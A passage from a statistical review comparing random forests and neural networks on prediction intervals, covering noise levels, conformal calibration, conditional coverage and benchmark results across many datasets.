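*Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) challenges degrees of freedom as the explanation. It reports that they do not always track accuracy, and argues for measuring separately how much a forest smooths its predictions for training cases and for new cases. The older explanation, that random feature choice makes the trees less correlated, is also incomplete. In the simulation by Revelas and colleagues, random feature choice reduced the correlation between trees from 0.11 to 0.07 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.05, and from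 0.14 to 0.05 at a ratio of 6. The reduction was therefore larger in the clean data, where forests did worse. Revelas and colleagues conclude that forests do well in noisy data because variance is then the larger part of the model error, and reducing it is worth some extra bias.

They also replicated an exception, in which the true mean rises with one feature and drops by 1 where a second feature is between 0.6 and 0.65. Forests predicted better than bagging at every noise level, and the advantage was largest in the cleanest data, where bagging's total squared error was 37% higher. A tree that can always use the first feature probably tends to split on it and miss the narrow drop, while a tree that sometimes has only the second feature available can find it. At a fixed, moderate signal-to-noise ratio, Revelas and colleagues found that irrelevant features tended to favour bagging and correlated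 features to favour forests.

Limiting tree depth is another way to reduce complexity. In *Trees, Forests, Chickens, and Eggs*, Zhou and Mentch (2021) simulated linear relationships with 100 training cases and ten features. At signal-to-noise ratios of 0.05 and 0.14, error was lowest with shallow trees and rose with depth. At 0.42 and 2.07, accuracy improved with depth before levelling off. *Alpha-Trimming* (2024) applies the same idea locally, pruning trees in data where the ratio differs between regions. Shallow trees also harm quantile regression forests less when the data are noisy, because differences between the neighbours' means then add little to the interval width.

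These studies show that a forest's default settings suit noisy data better than clean data. However, they only compare one kind of tree ensemble with another, and a network can get similar shrinkage from weight decay or early stopping, so the results do not show that forests are better than well-tuned networks in noisy data.

### What networks could gain from a smooth signal

The argument for using networks on clean data is that they have less bias than forests when the true mean changes smoothly. A tree approximates a slope with steps, but a network can represent a straight line exactly.

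Suppose the true mean rises linearly with one evenly distributed feature and has a variance of 1 across 1,000 training cases. A tree with K equally wide leaves has an average squared bias of 1/K² and a variance of σ²K/1,000. If the network has no bias and 20 degrees of freedom, its variance is 20σ²/1,000.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Best number of leaves | Tree's model error | Network's model error |
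|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 23 | 0.0057 | 0.0033 |

Meng and Li describe this pattern, in which the tree has the lower error in noisy data and the network has the lower error in clean data. But it depends on the tuning, because the tree has the best number of leaves for each noise level, while the network always has 20 degrees of freedom. If weight decay reduced the network to nearly a straight line, with two degrees of freedom, its error at a ratio of 0.05 would be 0.04, and it would have a lower error than the tree at every ratio. A forest would also do better than the single tree, because averaging trees with different split points smooths the steps.

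The differences in the table would change the width of prediction intervals by less than 1%. These differences could be much larger with many relevant features, because a tree then has too few cases to make its leaves narrow along every one of them.

For theoretical support, Meng and Li cite Cao and colleagues (2022) and Kou and colleagues (2023), who studied when networks predict well despite fitting noise. Both papers cover two-layer convolutional networks, a type mainly used for images, and neither compares the networks' prediction intervals with those of forests.

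### Simulations that measure coverage at different noise levels

Ramosaj tested 95% random forest prediction intervals at signal-to-noise ratios of 0.5, 1 and 3, with 100 to 1,000 training cases, four mean functions and four noise distributions. At a ratio of 1, intervals built from out-of-bag errors had coverage close to 95%. Quantile regression forests gave wider intervals, and their coverage often differed from 95%, especially in small samples.

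The best way to use the out-of-bag errors depended on the noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 3, the raw errors gave the best marginal coverage, and Ramosaj's correction for the limited number of trees made the intervals too narrow. At 0.5, a half-strength correction did best, and intervals from the quantiles of the raw errors became less accurate. The correction's formula helps to explain this, because part of it depends on the largest squared prediction, which need not fall with the noise. With 500 trees and a largest prediction of 3, this part subtracts 0.14 from the estimated variance, which is 7% of a variance of 2 but 43% of a variance of one third.

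*Predictions by Random Forests* (Kormilez, Laabs and König, 2021) compared confidence intervals for forests based on the infinitesimal jackknife with those based on Mentch and Hooker's variance estimate. It used simulated data with various sample sizes and signal-to-noise ratios, and data on stroke patients. The infinitesimal jackknife's 95% intervals covered too little with small datasets and small forests, and Mentch and Hooker's covered too much. Adding trees lowered coverage for both methods. This would bring Mentch and Hooker's coverage closer to 95%, but it is hard to reconcile with the infinitesimal jackknife's low coverage in small forests. The published abstract includes neither coverage figures nor the effect of the signal-to-noise ratio.

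For networks, the best evidence is a simulation by Meng and Li. They kept the features and the function from their first yes/no setting, but recorded the number of yes outcomes in five trials per case instead of one. This cuts the variance of the observed share of yes outcomes to a fifth, which makes the signal-to-noise ratio five times as high without rescaling the features. The table shows the widths of the network's 95% confidence intervals for the probability, with coverage in brackets.

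| Cases (subset) | One trial per case | Five trials per case |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (121) | 0.46 (91.7%) | 0.26 (94.0%) |
| 400 (163) | 0.43 (94.0%) | 0.27 (93.5%) |
| 400 (220) | 0.39 (94.6%) | 0.28 (95.0%) |
| 700 (189) | 0.31 (93.6%) | 0.21 (93.2%) |
| 700 (262) | 0.28 (93.9%) | 0.21 (94.3%) |
| 700 (364) | 0.26 (93.5%) | 0.21 (93.5%) |

In cleaner data, the network's intervals became 19% to 43% narrower, and their coverage stayed between 93% and 95%. The calculation for Revelas and colleagues' forests suggests that the forests' coverage would fall sharply instead. The training may explain some of the network's result. The loss adds up all five trials, so a fixed amount of weight decay has less influence, which may reduce the network's bias.

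Meng and Li did not fit forests to the five-trial data. No study published through 2026 appears to have varied the noise and measured the prediction intervals of both a network and a forest.

### What would settle the matter

The next step for confidence intervals is to fit the forest to the five-trial data. With 400 cases and subsets of 121, the forest's standard error on the log-odds scale was 0.33 with one trial, and its typical bias was about 0.21. If using five trials divides the standard error by √5 and leaves the bias unchanged, coverage would fall from 89% to about 74%. That drop would confirm that a network's confidence intervals are more reliable than a forest's in data with little noise, at least for this function. If the forest's coverage stayed near 90%, the argument from bias would be wrong here.

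Marginal coverage alone is a poor test of prediction intervals in noisy data. In the first example, ignoring a model error of 0.16 lowered coverage by only two percentage points at a noise variance of 1. With 500 test cases, measured coverage varies by chance with a standard deviation of about one point. The experiment outlined earlier, which varies only the noise, should therefore also measure coverage in separate regions such as peaks and edges. Both models would also need retuning at every noise level. If forests still had the smaller model error in noisy data and networks in clean data, the difference would come from the models themselves rather than their default settings.

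## Which intervals follow noise that varies between cases

When noise varies within a dataset, intervals with correct marginal coverage may have the wrong coverage for particular cases. Suppose the noise is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 in half the cases and 3 in the other half, and a model predicts every conditional mean exactly. A constant interval with 90% marginal coverage extends 3.85 to either side of the prediction. It covers nearly 100% of outcomes in the low-noise half and 80% in the high-noise half. To cover 90% in each half, the intervals would have to extend 1.64 to either side in the low-noise half and 4.93 in the high-noise half.

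The ideal intervals in this example are also 15% narrower on average than the constant ones, but as shown earlier, a smaller average width doesn't always mean better intervals. If only a tenth of the cases are noisy and their standard deviation is 5, a constant interval of ±2.10 has 90% marginal coverage. It is narrower than the ideal intervals, which average ±2.30, but covers only 33% of outcomes in the noisy cases. *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks* reports surprisingly narrow constant-width intervals on real data and raises the same possibility.

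### Why no guarantee can hold for every case

Barber and colleagues explain that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution when features are continuous, because the data can never rule out a sudden change exactly at the new case's features.

To see why this leads to infinite width, suppose a range of feature values is so narrow that only one patient in a million falls inside it. The chance that any of 1,000 training patients does is 0.1%. Suppose also that a second population is identical, except that operations on patients in this range always last 10,000 minutes. In 99.9% of samples, no training patient falls in the range, so the training data don't reveal the difference and the method returns the same interval for both populations. To cover 90% of these patients in the second population, the interval must therefore contain 10,000 minutes about 90% of the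 time in the first population too. The same argument works for any other duration, so every possible value must lie inside the interval about 90% of the time, which makes its expected width infinite.

One method does meet the guarantee, by ignoring the data and returning the whole number line with 90% probability and an empty interval otherwise. Confidence intervals face a similar limit, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites several proofs that inference on the conditional mean or median is impossible without assumptions about the distribution.

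### Weaker guarantees that remain possible

The simplest weaker guarantee covers groups chosen in advance, such as men under 25. The hospital calibrates separately in each group, using only errors from that group. In the two-group example, this gives the ideal half-widths of 1.64 and 4.93. But each group has less calibration data. If the hospital divides 990 calibration operations into ten groups of 99, the standard deviation of actual coverage in each group is 3 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a single set of 990. The noise may also vary within a group.

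Barber and colleagues extend this to overlapping groups, such as all sets of patients within some distance of a central point. For each new case, their method calculates the required error quantile in every permitted group that contains the case and makes up at least a share δ of the calibration cases, then uses the largest. The intervals are close to the best possible of this kind if the VC dimension of the collection of groups is small enough compared with δm/(log m)², where m is the number of calibration cases. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way, and it is 11 for balls in ten features. With 10,000 calibration cases and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 12 times an unspecified constant, so the theory may require very large calibration sets. Finding the largest quantile can also take too much computation.

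Another option is to accept a guarantee that holds only in the limit of large samples. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, proved that conformalized quantile intervals approach the ideal ones if the quantile estimates approach the true quantiles and some further conditions hold. Coverage then approaches 90% for all cases except a set whose share of the population shrinks to zero. Constant-width intervals lack this property when the noise varies, however well the model predicts the mean. The theorem applies to a forest or a network only if its quantile estimates are consistent. Meinshausen's proof provides some support for this in forests.

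Dewolf's thesis, *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024), examines conditional validity both for calibration by group and for errors scaled by their estimated size. Its theory starts from pivotal quantities, whose distribution does not depend on the unknown parameters. If the error divided by its estimated size is such a quantity, with the same distribution for every case, then one threshold gives every case the same coverage, and correct marginal coverage implies correct conditional coverage.

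With the true standard deviations of 1 and 3, a threshold of 1.645 gives the ideal intervals. But calibration cannot correct a wrong ratio between the estimated standard deviations. If a model estimates them as 1.5 and 2.5, calibration sets the threshold at about 1.60, which gives half-widths of 2.4 and 4.0. These intervals cover 98% of outcomes in the low-noise group and 82% in the high-noise group, which is only slightly better than the constant interval.

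### Measuring coverage in parts of the data

An obvious check is to sort test cases into groups and count the misses in each, but this is unreliable when the groups are small. With 50 test cases in a group and true coverage of 90%, measured coverage has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points. With more than a few features, there are also too many possible groups to check by hand.

Worst-slab coverage, which Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi proposed in 2021, automates the search. A slab is the set of cases for which a weighted sum of the features, such as 2 × age + body weight, lies between two limits. The calculation draws many sets of weights at random, sorts the cases by each weighted sum, and finds the lowest coverage in any slab that contains at least a given share of the cases.

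Searching for the lowest coverage also picks up chance variation. If intervals have exactly 90% coverage everywhere, the worst of 20 separate groups of 50 cases will still have a measured coverage of about 81% on average, and a slab search examines far more than 20 groups. One remedy is to find the worst slab in one part of the test data and measure its coverage in another. But *Conformal Prediction Assessment* reports that this version often gives values close to the nominal level and may hide local failures, so its experiments mainly use the version without the split. Values from the unsplit version are useful for comparing methods on the same data, but they cannot be read as the coverage of an actual group of patients. They also depend strongly on the weights the search draws at random.

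*Conformal Prediction Assessment*, published in April 2026, proposes to learn the coverage as a function of the features:

1. Split the data in half at random and build the interval method on the first half.
2. For each case in the second half, record whether the interval contains the outcome.
3. Train a classifier to predict this yes/no result from the features, and adjust its probabilities to match observed frequencies.
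4. Repeat this for five random splits and average the predicted probabilities.

The Conditional Validity Index is the average absolute gap between the predicted coverage and the nominal level. For the constant interval in the first example, a perfect classifier would predict coverage of 100% and 80%, so the index would be 10 percentage points, half from coverage that is too high and half from coverage that is too low.

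Simulations can test the index, because the true coverage of an interval from l to u is known exactly when the mean μ, the noise level σ and the distribution function F of the standardized noise are known:

F((u − μ)/σ) − F((l − μ)/σ).

With 2,000 simulated cases, the index ranked nine interval methods much as their true coverage did. The rank correlation, which gave more weight to pairs of methods that differed a lot, ranged from 0.78 to 0.90 across four settings, reaching 0.90 with a linear mean and normal noise of varying size. The recommended minimum is about 800 cases, half of them for the classifier. Logistic regression failed as the classifier in a nonlinear setting because no weighted sum of the features could describe where coverage was low. A classifier can also miss failures in very small regions, for the same reason that no guarantee can rule them out.

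The framework's worked example is the hourly number of bicycle rentals. Constant-width intervals had close to 90% marginal coverage, but coverage fell below 60% in rush hours, particularly on days warmer than 20°C, and was too high at night. Scaling the errors reduced the shortfall, and conformalized quantiles largely removed it. More data would not have fixed the constant-width intervals. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* includes a proof that, under fairly general conditions, their coverage at each feature value converges to a level that need not be 90%. The comparison covered nine methods, which used forests, boosted trees and linear models but not neural networks.

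### How forests and networks track a changing noise level

A quantile regression forest estimates the noise from the outcomes of neighbouring cases. If the noise changes suddenly, neighbours on the other side of the change distort the estimate. Suppose the noise's standard deviation jumps from 1 to 3 at age 60, while the mean outcome stays constant. The table shows the 90% intervals that a forest with many neighbours would give patients just below and just above 60.

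| Patient | Weight on neighbours from the other side | Half-width | Half-width needed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 60 | 30% | 2.95 | 1.64 | 99.7% |
| Just above 60 | 30% | 4.40 | 4.93 | 86% |
| Just below 60 | 50% | 3.85 | 1.64 | nearly 100% |
| Just above 60 | 50% | 3.85 | 4.93 | 80% |

With weights of 50%, the forest gives the constant interval from the first example. This would happen for patients of every age if the trees never split on age and half of all patients were over 60. Ordinary trees choose splits that separate average outcomes, so they may rarely split on age if it affects only the noise. Irrelevant features make the problem worse, because the trees sometimes split on them instead of on age.

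Gradual changes in noise cause smaller errors. Suppose the standard deviation rises by the same percentage each year, from 1 at age 40 to 3 at age 80, and the forest uses neighbours within five years of a patient. At 60, the older and younger neighbours almost balance, and the estimated standard deviation is less than 1% too high. At 80, the oldest age in the data, all neighbours are younger. If they are spread evenly between 75 and 80, the estimate is about 6.5% too low and the interval covers about 88% of outcomes.

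A network can learn the upward trend from patients of all ages and follow it to the edge of the data. It can approximate a jump with a steep slope, but early stopping and weight decay flatten that slope, so a network may blur a sudden change too. But training does push the network to find changes in the noise, because both the Gaussian loss and the pinball loss fall when the predicted spread becomes more accurate, even if the mean is the same everywhere.

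The network's characteristic mistake is to treat a poor fit as noise, and the Gaussian loss can make this mistake persist. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 but the predicted mean is too low by 2 in some region. The average squared error there is 1 + 2² = 5, so a mean-variance network whose predicted variance matches this error gives a 90% interval of ±3.68, which covers about 95% of outcomes. The mistake therefore affects the interval's width more than its coverage, and users may wrongly conclude that these outcomes are unpredictable. Forests make a similar mistake when the true means of the neighbours differ.

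### Simulations with changing noise

Conformalized quantiles had an average width of 1.99 in the forest simulation by Romano and colleagues described earlier, compared with 2.91 for constant intervals and 2.86 for scaled errors. The data had one feature, x, spread evenly between 1 and 5, and 2,000 cases for training and calibration. The outcome was a Poisson count with a mean of sin²(x) + 0.1, plus a little normal noise. About 90% of counts are zero where the mean is lowest, at 0.1, so a very short interval is enough there, but an interval has to include counts of 0, 1 and 2 to reach 90% where the mean is highest, at 1.1.

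In addition, 1% of cases received a normal error with a standard deviation of 25. These outliers add about 0.2 to the average absolute error, more than the 0.18 that the counts contribute where they vary least. A forest that predicts the average error size is sensitive to them, while the 5% and 95% quantiles hardly change. The advantage of the quantile intervals may therefore come as much from resisting outliers as from following the noise. When Romano and colleagues predicted the median instead of the mean, the average width of the scaled intervals stayed at 2.86. This does not show how much the outliers matter, because an ordinary forest still predicted the error sizes.

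The simulation in *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks* is harder and used only networks. It has 100 features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only the sum s of the first five affects the outcome:

y = 2 sin(πs) + πs + noise, with noise variance 1 + s².

The noise standard deviation is 1.8 at s = 1.5 and 3.6 at s = 3.5. Each of the ten repetitions used 75,000 cases for training, 25,000 for calibration or tuning and 20,000 for testing. All networks had one hidden layer of 200 units.

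Calibrated quantile networks had coverage close to 90% over most of the range of s. Their intervals were too wide only for the lowest sums, where data are scarce. Only about 625 of the 75,000 training cases, or one in 120, have a sum below 1. Without calibration, the quantile network covered too few outcomes at every noise level. Mean-variance networks did as well as the calibrated quantile networks, but the noise was normal, which is the assumption behind their Gaussian loss. Constant-width intervals and a quality-driven network covered too much where the noise was low and too little where it was high.

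The failure of the constant intervals would have been hard to detect from their average width. Sesia and Candès, who repeated the simulation, give the ideal average width as 8.91. A constant interval around a perfectly predicted mean would need a width of about 9.1, only 2% more, for 90% marginal coverage. But it would cover about 99% of outcomes at s = 1.5 and 79% at s = 3.5.

Sesia and Candès found that the average width and coverage of conformalized quantile intervals approached those of the ideal intervals as the dataset grew. Adding the same amount to both ends of every interval usually gave narrower intervals than stretching each one in proportion to its width, and did so on all 12 real datasets they tried. They recommend using 70% to 90% of the data for training, because using less makes the quantile estimates too poor to follow the noise, while using more leaves so little calibration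 data that actual coverage varies too much between splits. Their experiments included both quantile regression forests and networks, but the simulation compares calibration methods rather than the two models.

### Scores that include model uncertainty

Intervals that follow the noise can still be too narrow where training data are scarce, because the error in the predicted mean is larger there. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 minutes everywhere, while the error in the predicted mean has a standard deviation of 2 minutes for typical patients and 20 minutes for unusual ones. An interval of ±16.4 minutes, based on the noise alone, covers 89% of typical patients but only 54% of unusual ones. If 1% of patients are unusual, they lower marginal coverage by less than half a percentage point.

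*Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with EPICSCORE, which works with any conformal score, such as the absolute error. The method splits the calibration set in two and fits a Bayesian model to the first part to predict the distribution of scores given a case's features. This predicted distribution includes the model's uncertainty. The method then replaces each score in the second part with its percentile in the predicted distribution, and uses these percentiles to set a threshold. If the threshold is the 92nd percentile, and the predicted 92nd percentile of the absolute error is 17 minutes for a typical patient and 37 for an unusual one, their intervals are ±17 and ±37 minutes.

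The usual rank argument still guarantees marginal coverage for EPICSCORE. Cabezas and colleagues also prove that its conditional coverage approaches the nominal level as the calibration set grows. In a one-dimensional illustration with almost no training data between 7 and 8, ordinary conformal intervals stayed narrow in the gap, while those from EPICSCORE widened. On an image classification task, EPICSCORE improved a measure of coverage across prediction sets of different sizes by 33% over a standard conformal method.

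Neither kind of support shows that the width in the gap is right. Where there are no calibration cases, the width depends on the Bayesian model's assumptions. Cabezas and colleagues used Gaussian processes, networks with dropout and sums of Bayesian trees. These models can behave very differently far from the data, because tree predictions stay constant beyond the last split. The extra split of the data also leaves fewer cases for calibration. Related methods are tied to particular scores. Rossellini and colleagues (2024) adjust conformalized quantiles by the disagreement within an ensemble, and Cocheteux and colleagues (2025) use dropout to scale the errors.

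### Testing both models against known noise

None of these simulations gives coverage at each noise level for both a forest and a network. Adding a quantile regression forest to the 100-feature simulation would be an easy first step. Few training cases will be close to a new case on all five relevant features, so the neighbours of a case with a high sum will tend to have lower sums and less noise. After calibration, the forest's intervals should therefore cover too few outcomes at high sums and too many at low ones. If they do not, this blurring matters less than expected.

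A fuller experiment would compare data in which one feature controls the noise and others control the mean with data in which the same feature controls both. The noise should change gradually in some runs and jump in others, and the numbers of irrelevant features and training cases should also vary. Both models should estimate quantiles and be corrected with the same conformal method and calibration set. Since the noise is known, the experimenter can calculate the average gap between true conditional coverage and 90% without slabs or a classifier.

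If forests fail because their splits don't account for differences in noise, their gap should be larger when the feature that determines the noise does not affect the mean. If networks' noise estimates include error from poor fit, their intervals should be too wide where their predicted means are worst. If the gap is smaller for networks when the noise changes gradually and smaller for forests when it jumps, then neither model adapts better in general, and the choice between them should depend on how the noise is expected to change.

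## Whether the choice of model still matters after calibration

Calibrating a forest and a network on the same held-out cases gives both the same marginal coverage, however good their original intervals were. After that, the models can differ only in the width of their intervals and in how coverage varies between cases. One view is that these differences are small, so the choice of model is secondary. Another is that calibration corrects only average coverage, so the model still determines how wide the intervals are and for which cases they fail.

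### Eleven datasets with almost equal averages

The main evidence for the first view comes from a 2019 paper in which Romano and colleagues introduced conformalized quantile regression. This method shifts the ends of a model's quantile intervals by an amount learned on held-out cases. They compared forests of 1,000 trees with networks of two hidden layers on eleven datasets, including medical spending, bicycle rentals, school test results and comments on blogs and Facebook. The table shows interval widths averaged over 20 random splits at a nominal level of 90%, with coverage in brackets.

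| Intervals | Forest | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Constant width, calibrated | 2.24 (90.0%) | 2.16 (89.9%) |
| Scaled errors, calibrated | 1.82 (90.0%) | 1.81 (90.0%) |
| Quantiles, not calibrated | 2.23 (92.6%) | 1.49 (88.5%) |
| Quantiles, calibrated | 1.41 (90.3%) | 1.40 (90.1%) |

Before calibration, the forest's quantile intervals were 50% wider than the network's. Afterwards, the widths differed by less than 1%. Switching from constant widths to calibrated quantiles narrowed both models' intervals by more than a third, so the type of interval mattered far more than the choice between a forest and a network. But the choice of model can still matter. Constant-width intervals around a ridge regression, a linear model, averaged 3.06, more than a third wider than those of the forest or the network.

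The change in coverage explains little of the change in width. If errors were normal, lowering coverage from 92.6% to 90.3% would narrow an interval by 7%, but the forest's quantile intervals narrowed by 37%. The network's coverage rose, which should have made its intervals about 4% wider, yet they became 6% narrower. Both models' intervals narrowed even though half of the training data was set aside for calibration.

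Part of the explanation is that Romano and colleagues tuned the calibrated forest's starting quantiles instead of fixing them at 5% and 95%. They used cross-validation to make the intervals as narrow as possible, and this selected quantiles spanning less than the nominal 90%. As with QOOB, starting from inner quantiles probably made the forest's estimates more reliable. The uncalibrated forest kept the 5% and 95% quantiles, so the comparison can't separate the effect of tuning from that of calibration.

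Averaging over datasets can also make intervals look narrower after calibration. Suppose a model's errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 on one dataset and 3 on another, and its uncalibrated intervals cover 80% of outcomes on the first and 97% on the second. Average coverage is 88.5% and average width is 7.8. Calibrating both to 90% widens the first set of intervals from 2.6 to 3.3 and narrows the second from 13.0 to 9.9. The average width therefore falls to 6.6, even though average coverage rises.

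The averages of 1.41 and 1.40 can also hide differences between the two models on individual datasets. On the two Facebook datasets, for example, the calibrated forest covered too many outcomes because many calibration scores were tied. Romano and colleagues divided each outcome by its mean absolute value, so datasets whose outcomes vary greatly relative to their mean have the widest intervals and affect the average most. If intervals on one dataset are 0.2 wide, a 20% difference between the forest and the network changes the eleven-dataset average by less than 0.004.

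### Ten datasets with different results

Dewolf and colleagues published interval widths for each of ten datasets. They trained every model on half of the training data, calibrated it on the other half, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The table shows widths in standard deviations of the outcome, and all the intervals in it cover 89% to 91% of outcomes. The forest and the plain network have constant-width intervals, while the quantile network's intervals vary in width.

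| Dataset | Forest | Plain network | Quantile network | Forest ÷ plain network | Ratio expected from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Ship propulsion | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Power plant | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Robot arm | 0.87 | 1.14 | 1.08 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Property prices | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
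| Crime | 2.01 | 2.02 | 1.70 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Facebook comments | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Blog comments | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Traffic | 2.31 | 2.72 | 2.94 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| School tests | 3.02 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The forest's intervals were narrower than the plain network's on all ten datasets, by 1% to 46%. The last column tests whether accuracy explains this. On a given dataset, a model's typical error is proportional to √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variance that the model explains. If calibrated widths are proportional to typical errors, their ratio should be

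√[(1 − R² of the forest) / (1 − R² of the network)].

For concrete strength, the forest's R² was 0.872 and the network's was 0.833, which gives √(0.128/0.167) = 0.88. The actual ratio of interval widths was 0.89. The two ratios differ by no more than about 0.03 on six of the ten datasets. On the blog and traffic data, the network's R² varied so much between splits that the calculation means little. On the ship data, the forest's intervals were much narrower than its R² would suggest, perhaps because most of its errors were tiny and a few large ones lowered its R². For constant-width intervals, then, the choice of model usually still mattered after calibration, mainly because one model predicted better.

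The quantile network had narrower intervals than the forest on three datasets: by 15% for crime, 24% for Facebook comments and 44% for blog comments. Only the network's intervals could vary in width, so this does not show that networks suit such data better. The two comment datasets are extremely skewed, and most cases need only a short interval. Romano and colleagues found almost equal average widths on eleven datasets, including these two, after having the forest predict quantiles too.

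The forest's advantage over the plain network may also depend on the settings. Dewolf and colleagues used networks with a single hidden layer of 64 units and at most 100 passes through the data, and forests of 100 trees with default settings. Training on only half of the data seems to have hurt the networks noticeably. On the robot-arm data, the quantile network's R² fell from 0.936 with all of the training data to 0.889 with half, while the forest reached 0.930 with half.

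Models whose assumptions were badly wrong still had very wide intervals after calibration. On the two comment datasets, mean-variance networks and deep ensembles had average widths roughly a hundred times those of the other models, and Dewolf and colleagues left their results out of the tables even after calibration. Both kinds of network train on the Gaussian loss, which is sensitive to extreme outcomes. On the robot-arm data, a calibrated Gaussian process had intervals 3.05 wide, three and a half times as wide as the forest's at the same coverage.

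In the school data, the noise is so large that the choice of model hardly matters. The 5th to 95th percentiles of all school test results span 3.24 standard deviations, so a 90% interval could be that wide without using the features at all. The forest's intervals were only 7% narrower than this, and the network's only 4%. For the power plant, the corresponding range is 3.49 standard deviations, and the forest's intervals were 81% narrower.

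### The cost of calibration data

A forest can also be trained and calibrated on the same cases by using its out-of-bag errors, an advantage that these comparisons exclude. Johansson and colleagues proposed this form of conformal prediction for forests in 2014, but Dewolf and colleagues note that the original version has no formal guarantee of coverage.

A later version restores the guarantee by picking a training case at random for each new case. Only the trees grown without that training case make the new prediction, and the out-of-bag errors of all the other training cases set the width. But each prediction then uses only about 37% of the trees, so it is less accurate, especially in small forests.

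The possible gain from not setting data aside for calibration is about as large as many differences between models. When Dewolf and colleagues used 75% of the data for training instead of 50%, the average interval width fell by 7% with no significant change in coverage. When they trained and calibrated on the same cases without out-of-bag correction, the coverage of some models dropped sharply.

### Changing the score instead of the model

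Guo, Luo and Zhou (2026), in *Fast Conformal Prediction using Conditional Interquantile Intervals*, kept the model fixed and changed only how they turned its quantiles into calibrated intervals. Conformalized quantile regression usually starts from a lower and an upper quantile that leave out equal shares of the outcomes, which does not give the shortest interval when outcomes are skewed. For example, if delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 hour, the range from the 5% to the 95% quantile contains 90% of delays and is 2.94 hours wide, while the range from zero to the 90% quantile contains the same share and is 2.30 hours wide.

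Their method finds a short interval in four steps:

1. Train a network to predict many evenly spaced quantiles, for example 100 steps from the lowest to the highest.
2. For each calibration case, start with the shortest gap between neighbouring quantiles and keep adding the shorter of the two adjacent gaps until the interval contains the outcome.
3. Record the number of gaps used and find the k-th smallest of these numbers, with k as in split conformal prediction.
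4. Build the interval for each new case from that number of gaps.

A refined version breaks ties between calibration cases by the length of the last gap. The table compares both versions with conformalized quantile regression and a slower histogram-based method. It shows average interval widths on simulated data with 5,000 cases for training and calibration. All the methods used the same quantile network and covered 90% to 91% of outcomes.

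| Method | Mild skewness (0.66) | Strong skewness (2.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Conformalized quantile regression | 5.95 | 5.35 |
| Gaps between quantiles | 5.90 | 3.78 |
| Gaps between quantiles, refined | 5.72 | 3.64 |
| Histograms | 5.63 | 3.39 |

Changing the method narrowed the same network's intervals by 29% to 37% when skewness was strong, and by at most 5% when it was mild. A quantile regression forest could use the same scores, since it also estimates the whole distribution. A comparison that uses different scores for the forest and the network may therefore reflect the scores instead of the models.

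The shorter interval is not better for every purpose. In the delay example, all of its misses are delays above its upper limit. These occur in 10% of cases, compared with 5% for the wider interval. Its average interval score at the 90% level is also worse, at 4.30 compared with 3.97 (lower is better).

Simm, Beucler and Hoose (2026), in *PRecover 1.0*, used forests, boosted trees and networks to recover the rates of cloud processes such as rain freezing from the stored output of a weather model. Their intervals from conformalized quantile regression covered 88.1% of instantaneous rates and 87.0% of rates accumulated over time, somewhat below the 90% they give as an example target. They also rounded the ends of the intervals to orders of magnitude, partly to improve coverage. The coverage figures are overall results for the final models, so we cannot tell from them whether forests or networks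 gave better intervals.

### A benchmark of 81 datasets

*TabReliBench*, from October 2026, compares many more models, but no random forest. For each of its 81 regression datasets, it draws up to 10,000 cases, trains on half and tests on the other half, and repeats this five times. Every model predicts 199 quantiles, from 0.5% to 99.5%, and its 90% interval runs from the 5% to the 95% quantile. The models obtain these quantiles in different ways:

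- Seven pretrained networks, including four versions of TabPFN, return a predicted distribution without any further training. Each averages eight predictions from differently prepared versions of the data.
- BART, a Bayesian model that adds up many small trees, draws 1,000 possible outcomes for each new case, including noise.
- RealMLP, a network trained separately on each dataset, and XGBoost, which grows boosted trees, learn the quantiles with the pinball loss. Both have a standard version and a tuned version that tries 50 settings, and both hold back a fifth of the training cases to choose when to stop.

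The table describes their intervals before calibration. Coverage error is how far marginal coverage is from 90% plus how far coverage in the worst group is from 90%, in percentage points. R² and coverage error are medians over the datasets.

| Model | R² | Coverage error | Marginal coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven pretrained networks | 0.86 to 0.89 | 5.0 to 6.1 | Close to 90% | Narrow |
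| BART | 0.85 | 9.8 | Too high | Wider |
| RealMLP, tuned | 0.85 | 11.3 | Too low | Narrow |
| RealMLP, standard | 0.82 | 11.5 | Too low | Narrow |
| XGBoost, tuned | 0.74 | 23.7 | Far too low | Wide |
| XGBoost, standard | 0.57 | 34.9 | Far too low | Widest |

BART and the tuned RealMLP network had the same median R², 0.846, but BART's intervals were too wide and the network's were too narrow. The earlier comparisons between quantile regression forests and quantile networks showed much the same pattern. BART had higher coverage, but the network's predicted distributions were better overall, with a median score 14% better on the pinball loss averaged over all quantiles.

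XGBoost's poor intervals are probably due more to how it was trained than to its use of trees. On the benchmark's classification datasets, where XGBoost did not have to predict quantiles, its median accuracy was 88%, the same as BART's. On the regression datasets, it predicted far worse than BART. The limit of 256 rounds of boosting may have been too low for it to learn 199 quantiles.

The benchmark calibrated only the pretrained networks and BART. Conformalized quantile regression brought BART's marginal coverage close to 90% and made its intervals considerably narrower, while the pretrained networks' intervals changed less. After calibration, all seven networks still had narrower intervals than BART, so the choice of model still affected width at about the same marginal coverage. Some of this difference comes from accuracy. TabPFN's newest version had a median R² of 0.881, which would make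 its intervals roughly 12% narrower than BART's by the earlier calculation.

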